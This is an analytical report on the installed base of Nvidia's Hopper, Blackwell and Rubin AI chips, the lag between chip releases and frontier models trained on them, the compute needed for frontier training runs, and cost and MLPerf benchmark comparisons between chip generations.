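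The quarterly data are consistent with an often-repeated earlier figure, an Epoch AI estimate cited by Longterm Wiki that Hopper supplied 77% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. With Ampere chips sold since 2022 included, Hopper's share falls from 82% at the end of 2024 to 66% at the end of March 2025, passing 77% in late January.

IFP made its own estimate for the end of 2025 in the same paper as its count of clusters. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by that type's FP8 speed and gave the totals in zettaFLOP/s (10²¹ FLOP/s).

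| Chips | Number | FP8 speed per chip (petaFLOP/s) | Total (zettaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 | 3.56 million | 1.979 | 7.05 |
| H20 | 1.46 million | 0.296 | 0.43 |
| Blackwell | 3.1 million | 4.5 | 13.95 |

The two Hopper rows total 7.48 zettaFLOP/s, or 54% of Blackwell's 13.95.

IFP added figures for three periods to get 3.56 million chips. For 2023 and earlier, it took 900,000 chips from Epoch AI's data. For 2024, it subtracted 1 million H20s from a reported production of 3.5 million Hoppers, leaving 2.5 million. For 2025, it added 160,000 H100s and H200s, which is the weakest number in the calculation.

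IFP wrote that it had assumed Hoppers were 20% of the chips Nvidia produced in 2025. But its figure of 160,000 H100s and H200s is 620,000, or 20% of the Blackwell count alone, minus 460,000 H20s. If Hoppers were 20% of all the chips, there would have been 775,000 of them, including 315,000 H100s and H200s. Even 315,000 looks too low, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 707,000 H100s and H200s by late October.

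Using 707,000 raises Hopper's share from 35% to 38%. IFP also used 4.5 petaFLOP/s for every Blackwell, but most Blackwells were in GB200 and GB300 systems, where they reach 5.0. Correcting both numbers gives a share of 36%, because the two errors nearly cancel out.

Epoch AI's figure of 42% for Hopper's share in October is also consistent with IFP's result. If sales had continued at October's rate for the rest of the year, Hopper's share would have fallen to about 36% by 31 December. The two calculations share some data for 2023 but use different evidence for the later years, when Nvidia sold most of the chips.

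### Delivered chips and running chips

IFP described its totals as installed chips, but production and sales figures include chips that don't yet have a building or a power connection. In an analysis of who uses the world's AI chips, Epoch AI estimated that all chipmakers combined had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

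The delay matters more for Blackwell because so many of its chips were new. If all Nvidia chips take one quarter to install, Hopper still made up 45% of the running total for the two generations at the end of 2025, or 56% if they take two quarters. Blackwell had clearly overtaken Hopper in sales by the time of IFP's December count, but it may not have done so in chips that were switched on.

Either way, Hopper's share of computing power was far below the 18 places in 20 that it held in IFP's count.

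Nvidia's sales shifted to newer chips faster than the installed base did. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, based on sales data ending in October 2025. From July to September 2025, the B300 accounted for about 59% of estimated spending on Nvidia's AI chips, the B200 for 33%, and the H100 and H200 for 8%. In late 2025, however, Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 still made up more than 40% of all the Hopper and Blackwell computing power Nvidia had sold.

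### Sales in 2026

Growth in the computing power of chips sold has slowed since the rush for H100s that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

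According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the roughly 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 would grow to about 42 million a year later. Hopper's roughly 4.7 million would then be about 11% of the total across all chipmakers, excluding any H200s that Nvidia sold to China in 2026. Colossus 2 would have about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 were about 2% of what chipmakers had sold by September 2024, so the largest site has grown somewhat faster than the market.

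Google's TPUs now account for a large part of the growth in AI computing power. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, which was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and more than all of Colossus 2 had in late November. Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips therefore make up a shrinking share of the hardware available for training.

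### The Rubin ramp

Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter but had begun shipping them by October 2026, according to Epoch AI. Rubin sales came to $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

Rubin's revenue was almost twice the $11 billion that Nvidia earned from Blackwell in the quarter that ended in January 2025. But Nvidia had grown so much that Rubin made up only about 17% of its total revenue, whereas Blackwell had made up around a third of data center revenue. The next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of computing revenue. Nvidia's results for the quarter ending in January 2027 will show whether Rubin is spreading as quickly.

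Revenue alone is not enough to calculate the number of Rubin chips, because their average price is uncertain. If a Rubin GPU cost the same as a B300, about $43,000, $20 billion would buy 465,000 of them. At twice that price, $20 billion would buy 233,000, or about 1,080 racks of 72 GPUs per month. The number could be lower if the $20 billion includes networking equipment.

A rate of 1,000 racks a month is thus a reasonable round number for judging the scale of Rubin production at the end of 2026:

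1,000 racks × 72 GPUs = 72,000 GPUs a month

72,000 × 8.84 ≈ 637,000 H100e a month

At that rate, Nvidia would take ten weeks to ship as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in late November. For developers that train in 16 bits, it would take about five months.

The five large Rubin sites that Epoch AI expects to open between August 2027 and March 2028 would need about 1.3 million Rubin GPUs. Supplying them would take 18 months at 1,000 racks a month, even if nobody else bought any. Unless Nvidia raises production well above that rate, some of the sites will open late or use other chips.

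### Why another tracker found so few Blackwells

The sales estimates seem to conflict with a count in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, which listed 100,128 GB200 and GB300 GPUs as deployed on 1 July 2026, another 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced. Epoch AI's mid-June estimate for Colossus 2 alone was 440,000.

Epoch AI's chip counts differ from those in State of AI Report's *Compute Index* mostly because the two trackers accept different evidence. The index adds up chip numbers from company statements, filings, supercomputer lists and specialist publications. It leaves out Blackwell chips that a cloud company offers if the company does not disclose how many it has. Epoch AI estimates such numbers from a building's power capacity. It puts about 177,000 Blackwells at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, while the Azure entries in the October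 index add up to about 8,600.

The index also distinguishes delivered chips from operating ones more strictly than Epoch AI does. In October it listed at least 131,000 GPUs at Stargate Abilene as "installing", although Oracle had already delivered them.

Colossus 2 differs because better evidence was already available. The July index listed about 110,000 GPUs there and classed all of them as still being installed, but SpaceX's prospectus of 12 June had described 220,000 as online. Adding those would have more than tripled the index's deployed total. Epoch AI reached 440,000 by also counting the planned expansion described in the filing.

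By October the positions had reversed. The index had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 550,000 deployed GPUs, based on a 25 September post by Elon Musk. Epoch AI's estimate was still equivalent to 440,000 in early November. An owner's statement can therefore be more current than a satellite-based estimate, though it is harder to check.

Even reports that a cluster is running may be unreliable. In July, Air Street Press wrote that the AI company Mistral's French cluster of 13,800 GB300s had gone live, which helped push the deployed total above 100,000. By October, State of AI Report had moved the cluster back to "installing" because it had found no confirmation that the cluster was operating.

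These rules strongly affect the apparent mix of chip generations. The July index listed 460,904 deployed Hoppers and about 120,000 deployed Blackwells, including standalone B200s and B300s. From this, Air Street Press concluded that Hopper was "the installed base" and that Blackwell had only begun to arrive. But the Hoppers in the index were about 11% of the H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold. The Blackwells in the index were less than 5% of those sold by October 2025, eight months before the index's cutoff. The index is more useful as a record of documented clusters than as a measure of the installed base.

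Air Street Press also tracks how often AI papers mention each chip, and this changes even more slowly. It projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 in 2026, 9,823 of the H100 and H200, and 902 of Blackwell chips. Mentions of the H100 and H200 more than doubled in a year, while Nvidia was earning most of its revenue from newer chips. The largest AI companies publish less of their best work, so the figures mainly reflect hardware at universities and smaller organisations.

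### Owners, locations and uses

To divide estimated sales of Nvidia's chips among buyers, Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates of the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from each of the largest cloud companies. It adjusts these shares slightly to fit the companies' capital spending, then assigns each company a matching share of the chips, allowing for the lower prices large customers pay.

Epoch AI estimates from chip sales data that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration helps explain why public lists miss so much hardware.

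The method is much less reliable for comparing which chip generations different companies own. It divides Nvidia's sales in proportion to spending, so it assigns each large customer roughly the same mix of chips unless there is specific evidence about its purchases. If Microsoft bought mostly Blackwells in one quarter while Meta bought mostly Hoppers, the estimates might show no difference. Any error would carry over to the site estimates that rely on these figures.

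Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so estimates of each developer's computing power have to rely on evidence other than ownership figures. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes converting the company's annual power figures into computing power, using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold over time. This method cannot show whether OpenAI gets new chips earlier than other customers, because it assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips matches the market's.

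According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records indicate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. This is detailed enough to compare countries but not to locate individual campuses.

Sales figures also can't be used to determine how many chips share a network. By October 2025 Nvidia had sold enough Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for 21 clusters of 200,000 chips, but Colossus 1 was the only Hopper cluster of that size on the public list. The sales total would be the same whether the other chips were in a few large undisclosed clusters or in thousands of small ones.

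Sales figures also do not separate the chips that train models from those that serve users, search, advertising or cloud customers. Google is one of the few frontier developers that own most of their hardware, but Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses slightly less than half of Google's hardware.

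## Hardware reported for trained models and the lag behind chip releases

Sales records show when a chip generation reached customers, but not when developers trained a frontier model on it. The evidence for that comes from a few statements in which developers or chipmakers named the hardware used to train a particular model. Comparing these statements with shipping dates gives the training lag, the time from a chip's first volume shipments to the release of a frontier model trained on it.

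Writers also use "lag" for other delays. Chips often ship months after they are announced, and customers then need time to install enough of them for one of the largest clusters (the deployment lag). Developers may also keep training on a chip generation for years after the first model trained on it. Hopper's lag is 7 months, up to 20 months, 13 months or more than three years, depending on which delay is meant.

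The numbers in brackets in the table below are months since the chip's announcement in the shipments column, and months since its first volume shipments in the other columns.

| Generation | First volume shipments | One of the largest clusters | First known frontier model | Latest known frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | May 2020 (0) | Microsoft's cluster for GPT-4, by June 2022 (up to 25) | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 (17) | GPT-4 or later, March 2023 to November 2024 (34 to 54) |
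| Hopper | October 2022 (7) | Meta GenAI 2024a, by June 2024 (up to 20) | Inflection-2, November 2023 (13) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (38), partly on Blackwell |
| Blackwell | December 2024 (9) | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, October 2025 (10) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (12), partly on Hopper | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (21) |
| Rubin | Autumn 2026 (about 9 from formal launch) | None known, first expected in late 2027 | None known | None known |

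The dates shown for Microsoft's and Meta's clusters are dates by which they were running, so the clusters may have opened earlier. Developers may also have used the new chips earlier without saying so, so the models shown as the first may not be.

Nvidia and Microsoft trained Megatron-Turing NLG on about 4,500 A100s in Selene, Nvidia's own cluster. The start-up Inflection AI trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s. Neither model needed the largest cluster of its day, and both came out months before the dates in the table's cluster column.

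### The four-year pattern

In its December 2025 paper on chip exports, IFP wrote that recent chip generations had been used to train frontier models for roughly four years on average. If Hopper followed this pattern, it would stay relevant to frontier training throughout 2026.

The figure almost certainly comes from an analysis by Epoch AI, which found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a commercial chip design and the publication of the last frontier model known to have used it. Epoch AI combined its databases of AI models and chips, and counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

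Chips still in use have no final model yet, so the researchers excluded the two designs, out of 14, that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months. They chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same chip were shorter than that.

| Chip designs | Models counted | Number of designs | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 and newer | Frontier | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
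| Older than the V100 | Frontier | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| All | Frontier | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |
| Nvidia V100 and newer | All notable models | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3 to 6.5 years |

The four-year pattern is based on five chip designs. Epoch AI prefers them to the older ones because they date from the period of industrial-scale training. Designs from the V100 onward trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for earlier chips. Hopper's history so far supports that choice. A lifespan of 2.7 years would have ended its frontier use in mid-2025, but IFP found that in December 2025 most of the recently published frontier models had used Hopper chips.

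Publication dates make the lifespans slightly too long, because developers usually finish training weeks or months before they announce a model. Epoch AI knew the chips behind 64 of 88 frontier models, and nine of the other 24 might affect the results. The missing data can only make the lifespans too short, because each lifespan ends at the chip's last known use and an undisclosed model may have used it later. It can also make the measured training lag too long, because an undisclosed model may have used the chip earlier.

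The four years also include a lag of about a year before the first model trained on a given chip comes out, which leaves around three years of new frontier models trained on that chip. Late in that period, the chip may be used to train only the ninth- or tenth-largest model, which counts as much in this analysis as the largest.

For Hopper, 3.9 years after the H100's first shipments is September 2026, a little short of IFP's "throughout 2026", while 3.9 years after its announcement is February 2026. IFP suggested that the H200 might last well beyond 2026 because it came out later, though the paper dates the H200's release to March 2024 in some places and late 2024 in another. This argument is weak for training because the H200 is no faster than the H100 at arithmetic.

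### Models trained on Blackwell

IFP also wrote on 7 December 2025 that no published model was yet known to have been trained on Blackwell chips, and expected this to change in 2026. This changed four days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (Wccftech, 2025). Eassa's launch-day announcement for Nvidia, *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, listed both Hopper and GB200 (Blackwell) systems among the hardware used to train and run the model, but did not specify how much of the training took place on each.

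Developers had been training on Blackwell for months by then. In April 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave announced that thousands of its GB200s were running and that Cohere, IBM and Mistral were using them to train models. OpenAI was still releasing models trained on Hopper chips that August. According to Nvidia, it trained its gpt-oss models on H100s.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, is the first known OpenAI model trained without Hopper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as "co-designed for, trained with, and served on" GB200 racks, and Nvidia says OpenAI used them for all of the training. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on Nvidia GPUs. CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story*, a weaker source, cites OpenAI as saying that the training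 took place on GB200s at Abilene. Only two buildings there were running at the time, so OpenAI had at most about 100,000 GPUs on the campus.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is the largest documented case. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on that many GPUs in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Jensen Huang identified the chips as Grace Blackwells, the family that includes the GB200, and mentioned plans for 400,000 GPUs, which is how many Stargate's Abilene site would hold with 50,000 in each of its eight buildings.

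PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) correctly refers to GPUs in its headline but describes 100,000 "server racks" in the text, which would hold 7.2 million GPUs.

| Model | Release | Reported training chips | Months after Blackwell's first volume shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | H100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Hopper and GB200 | 12 |
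| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | GB200 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | GB200 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | More than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | 21 |

All five models are OpenAI's, and most of the details come from OpenAI or Nvidia, which both benefit from publicising the newest hardware. Other developers may have adopted new chips faster or slower.

A developer can get the newest chips without being one of the largest buyers. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained its open model Trinity Large on 2,048 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, according to Nvidia. That is about 5,200 H100e. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that Midjourney trained version 8 of its image generator on a Blackwell cluster. These models provide little evidence about the lag at the frontier.

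### What happened during Astra's 21 months

Astra's timeline helps explain why a model can appear so long after its chips. Blackwell shipments began in December 2024. Abilene's second building, which brought the campus to about 100,000 GPUs, opened around 24 December 2025. The unofficial tracker *GPT 6* estimates that training began in January 2026 and that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, ended in July. OpenAI released the model about two months later.

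On these dates, about 12 of the 21 months passed before the cluster was ready, pretraining took six, and later training, testing and release took the rest. Some of the final delay was unrelated to hardware. The tracker records a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. Axios reports that the company also slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that Astra's hacking abilities might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold.

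Problems with new hardware may have added to the delay. When the Stratechery interviewer suggested that a "hard pickup" with Nvidia's systems had made it harder to release very large models on time, Brockman agreed.

A release date is an even weaker guide when a new model builds on an old one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text before later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Developers can therefore improve a model substantially without improving its pretraining, and much of a new model's training may have run on older chips. OpenAI has not explained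 which stages its statement about GPT-5.3-Codex covers, though Nvidia used the word "entirely".

### Google, Anthropic and Rubin

Reports on models trained on other companies' chips are much less specific. IFP says Google uses its own TPUs and Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, but calculating the lag behind a chip's release requires knowing which chip version a particular model was trained on.

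Outsiders sometimes try to infer the chips from a model's likely size. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Claude Mythos was designed for Google's TPU v7, which comes in groups of up to 9,216 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The guess is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because a model's size affects which chips can run it efficiently for customers, and a developer may train it on different ones.

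Nvidia published training benchmark results for its Vera Rubin racks on 16 November 2026, but no released frontier model is known to have been trained on them. If Rubin matched Blackwell's 12-month lag, the first frontier model trained on it would appear around autumn 2027.

### Whether faster releases have shortened the lag

The lag between a chip generation's release and the first known frontier model trained on it has changed little, from 17 months for Ampere to 13 for Hopper and 12 for Blackwell. The Blackwell figure rises to 14 months if we count only models trained entirely on Blackwell. Each figure is based on one model, and many developers don't disclose their hardware, so differences of a few months could be due to which developers happened to disclose theirs.

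The largest clusters adopted Blackwell much faster than they adopted Hopper. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 started up about 23 months after Hopper's first volume shipments, while Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s ten months after Blackwell's. Models trained on clusters of this size also arrived sooner. xAI released Grok 3, trained on Colossus 1, 28 months after Hopper began shipping, whereas Astra was released 21 months after Blackwell began shipping.

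Blackwell reached clusters of 100,000 chips sooner after its release than Hopper did, probably mainly because several companies were already building at that scale when it shipped. Nobody had built a cluster of 100,000 modern AI chips before 2024, so companies had to find the money, power and buildings for one before they could use Hopper at that scale. Nvidia's release schedule is probably not the main reason, since new architectures still arrive about two years apart.

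Longer training runs lengthen the lag between a chip's release and the models trained on it. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, because developers would lose more from missed improvements during a longer run than they would gain from the extra time. It projects that they will reach this limit around 2027. A nine-month run on a cluster that takes ten months to build would produce a model no sooner than 19 months after the chips first ship.

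That is close to the 22 months between the first shipments of Blackwell and Rubin. Astra came out when Rubin was about to succeed Blackwell. If both intervals stay about the same, models from the largest training runs will regularly come out when their chips are about to be superseded, even if developers install the chips as soon as they can.

IFP expected faster chip releases to shorten how long each generation stays useful for frontier training, and Hopper could be the first example. If GPT-5.2 was the last frontier model to use Hopper, the chip's lifespan was 3.2 years, about eight months shorter than the median for recent chips. But a single undisclosed Hopper-trained model from 2026 would lengthen that lifespan, so the apparent decline may only reflect missing information.

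### From the largest clusters to frontier training

IFP found Hopper chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful documented clusters, but OpenAI, at least, had already used the next generation for frontier training. GPT-5.2, released four days after IFP's finding, was trained partly on GB200s. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex two months after the finding.

A frontier training run does not have to use one of the largest clusters, and the cluster it uses may not be public. In 2023, Inflection AI's 5,000 H100s were enough to train a frontier model, though they would not have ranked among the top 20 clusters in December 2025. A developer can also reserve its newest chips for training while a larger cluster of older chips serves customers, and a count of clusters does not show which are used for each purpose.

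IFP's evidence from published models, like the cluster list, depended on voluntary disclosure and lagged events by months, so it was not an independent check. A model released in December may have started training in the spring, so the absence of Blackwell-trained models in early December reflected the chips developers had been using earlier in the year.

A company with new chips in its data centers may not have used them to train its latest model. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, which it had trained on Hopper H100s, in August 2025, the same month that Blackwell overtook Hopper in total computing power sold.

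The opening of the largest clusters sets the earliest possible date for models like Astra, because OpenAI could not train on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs before someone had built a cluster that held them. Most frontier models have needed far fewer GPUs, so their timing depends less on when the largest clusters open.

### How much of a large site a training run needs

Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

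Colossus 2 had about 1,475,000 H100e in late November. If all of its chips worked together at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a day:

1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.168 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

10²⁶ ÷ (1.168 × 10²¹) ≈ 85,600 seconds, or just under 24 hours

In 16-bit arithmetic, the same work would take about two days. No developer is likely to train a model this way, because Colossus 2 has three users and because each training step depends on the last, so adding chips eventually saves little time. Assuming a longer training period gives a better idea of the cluster a developer needs.

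| Length of run | H100e needed at 8 bits | H100e needed at 16 bits | Share of Colossus 2 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,462,000 | 2,924,000 | 99% |
| 10 days | 146,000 | 292,000 | 10% |
| 30 days | 48,700 | 97,500 | 3.3% |
| 90 days | 16,200 | 32,500 | 1.1% |

A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations at 8 bits would need about 6,400 GB200s, or 90 racks. Meta's cluster of 25,000 older H100s, the largest known in June 2024, could do the same number of operations in about two months at 8 bits or four months at 16 bits. This supports IFP's view that Hopper chips would remain useful for frontier training in 2026, but does not show that any developer used them for it.

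The size of the largest site is therefore a poor guide to how much computation went into most of the Claude models released in 2026. Kaplan's statement still allows for some much larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that "most" Claude models could exclude the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's most powerful. For the Opus 4 models, Nesov halved an earlier estimate to the computing power of about 25,000 H100s. That many chips running for three months at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed would perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below Kaplan's limit.

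Astra probably took far more computation. If OpenAI ran 100,000 GB200s at 40% of peak 8-bit speed for the estimated six months of pretraining, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, or half that in 16 bits. This estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI may not have used all the chips for the whole period. Even at that total, Colossus 2 could do the same work in about a month.

The gap between site size and training needs also matters for proposals to control AI development by monitoring large clusters. backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for such international agreements, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. In Nesov's example, Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and better methods have since cut the requirement to a third,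 so matching it would still take 10²⁶. Doing that in three months at 16-bit precision would require about 32,500 H100e, or 2% of Colossus 2.

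## Cost comparisons and benchmarks: why developers keep older chips

Many frontier training runs need only a small part of a large site, so developers can often choose between older and newer chips. Newer chips are faster, but each one costs more and uses more power, and the first systems of a new generation tend to be unreliable. The choice also depends on whether a company is filling a new building or already owns a working cluster.

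### The price of an equally fast cluster

In its December 2025 paper, IFP estimated that the H200 delivers about 70% as much FP8 speed per dollar as the B300. A Hopper cluster as fast as a B300 cluster would therefore cost roughly 50% more. The estimate uses the median rental price of an eight-GPU server.

| Server | Rent per hour | FP8 speed (petaFLOP/s) | Rent per petaFLOP/s | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
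| H200 | $22.58 | 16 | $1.41 | 10.2 kW |
| B200 | $35.40 | 36 | $0.98 | 14.3 kW |
| B300 | $41.24 | 36 | $1.15 | 15.1 kW |

On rent alone, the H200 reaches 81% of the B300's speed per dollar, and an equally fast cluster costs only 23% more. The rest of the gap comes from networking and energy. Using Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters that trained frontier models, IFP assumed that servers make up 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%. Matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. If the B300 cluster costs 100, the H200 cluster costs:

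Servers: 71 × 2.25 × (22.58 ÷ 41.24) ≈ 87.5

Networking: 19 × 2.25 ≈ 42.8

Energy: 10 × 2.25 × (10.2 ÷ 15.1) ≈ 15.2

Total: about 145

This is 45% more than the B300 cluster, or 69% of its speed per dollar, which IFP rounded to 50% and 70%.

More than half of the Hopper cluster's extra cost is networking, because IFP assumed that connecting a GPU costs about the same in every generation. Newer GPUs often have faster and presumably more expensive connections. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) lists 800-gigabit network ports for Quanta's B300 server. For Hopper, 400 gigabits is common. If connecting an H200 cost half as much as connecting a B300, the Hopper cluster would be only 24% more expensive.

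Comparing Hopper with the B300 favors Hopper, however, because B300 buyers pay for extra memory and FP4 speed that an FP8 comparison doesn't count. By the same method, an H200 cluster is 63% more expensive than a cluster of the cheaper B200s.

A separate estimate of ownership costs, from SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), gives a similar result. The report puts the full purchase cost, including networking and storage, at about $250,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server and $3.9 million for a 72-GPU GB200 rack. With running costs added, a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much per GPU to own as an H100. Its peak FP8 speed is 2.5 times as high, so matching that speed with H100s costs about 58% more. The cost ratio barely changed in the following year. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* lists hourly ownership costs for July 2026 of $1.86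 for a GB200 and $1.17 for an H100.

IFP describes its figures as high-level estimates. Large buyers negotiate prices well below the public rental rates, and their discounts may differ between generations. The calculation also assumes that a company can always buy more electricity. The H200 cluster needs 2.25 times as many servers and about 50% more server power, so a company can't use it if the building or grid connection is too small.

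### Measured training speeds

Peak speeds can exaggerate or understate what a new chip gains in practice. MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. In June 2025, MLCommons added a test based on Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B (MLCommons, 2025). The results below are Nvidia's entries with 512 GPUs. The last two times are calculated from speed ratios that Nvidia published later.

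| Chips | Lowest number format | Date of results | Training time | Speed relative to Hopper | Peak speed relative to Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | FP8 | June 2025 | 269 minutes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | FP8 | June 2025 | 121 minutes | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| GB200 | FP4 | November 2025 | About 84 minutes | Up to 3.2 | 5.1 |
| GB300 | FP4 | November 2025 | About 64 minutes | 4.2 | 7.6 |

In 8-bit training, the GB200 achieved most of the gain that its peak speed suggests. In 4-bit training, both Blackwell chips achieved a much smaller share of the gain that their peak speeds suggest, partly because much of the work in training does not run faster with FP4.

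Patel and Nishball's tests support the 8-bit result. H100s training a 405-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 43% of their peak FP8 speed, or 850 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Nvidia reports up to 1,960 teraFLOP/s for the GB200 on a similar model, 2.3 times the H100 figure. Neither figure is fully independent of Nvidia, because both come from its software and the H100 tests ran on one of its own clusters.

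The GB200 costs 1.6 times as much and has 2.2 times the measured speed, so it does about 39% more 8-bit training per dollar. With FP4, it does twice as much per dollar. Nvidia's own figure for FP4, "almost 2x", is based on public rental prices, and MLCommons has not verified it.

Customers report a wider range of gains. Nvidia says Cohere trained three times faster on GB200s, Thinking Machines Lab saw a twofold gain on GB300s, and Higgsfield cut its training time by 30%. Nvidia chose these examples and does not describe the comparisons in detail.

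The benchmark also shows performance differences that H100-equivalents don't capture. A GB300 and a GB200 each count as 2.5 H100e, but in the June 2026 results the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast with the same number of GPUs. Nvidia attributes this to the GB300's larger memory and power budget. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, found that one test took 30 to 35% longer on the GH200s in the UK's Isambard-AI than on the same number of H200s, which are also Hopper chips. The GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700, which explains most of the gap.

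MLPerf results need careful interpretation because most entrants sell the hardware and because training settings affect the times. In a division with looser rules, HPE cut the time for the 405-billion-parameter test on one GB300 rack from 475 minutes to 50 by changing the warm-up period and the amount of data per training step. Comparisons between chip generations are therefore most useful when the rules and the number of GPUs are the same.

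Larger clusters also get less from each chip. The cloud company CoreWeave trained a test model based on DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes with 2,048 GB300s and in 2.02 minutes with 8,192. Four times as many GPUs made the run only 2.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 69%, though CoreWeave calls the scaling "near-linear". On the Llama test, Nvidia kept 85% efficiency when it went from 512 to 5,120 Blackwells.

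### Early faults and maturing software

A benchmark run that lasts minutes is weak evidence that a cluster can work for months. Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, eight months after Blackwell began shipping. Developers were still using Hopper chips and Google's TPUs for those runs. The main problem was the copper wiring that links the 72 GPUs in a rack, which remained unreliable even after long testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding faults.

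In 8-bit training, the GB200 runs at 2.2 times the H100's speed and 1.6 times its cost, so it could lose about 28% of its running time, relative to the H100, before it became the more expensive choice. Nvidia also advises customers against assigning every server in a rack to a single job, so that one failure does not stop the whole rack's work. Its 2,496-GPU benchmark run used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. If the other eight stay idle, the GB200's advantage per dollar falls from 39% to 23%.

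Patel and Nishball considered Blackwell's start only slightly slower than those of earlier generations, and they expected large improvements by the end of 2025. OpenAI released its first model trained partly on GB200s in December 2025.

Better software made older chips faster and cheaper to train on. In Patel and Nishball's tests on the same hardware, 128 H100s, training speed on a model the size of GPT-3 rose during 2024 by 57% in 16-bit arithmetic and by 34% in FP8. The cost of FP8 training fell from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that a model learns from. These gains eventually slow down. On a smaller Llama model, speed improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, by which time the H100's Hopper generation had been in mass use for nearly two years.

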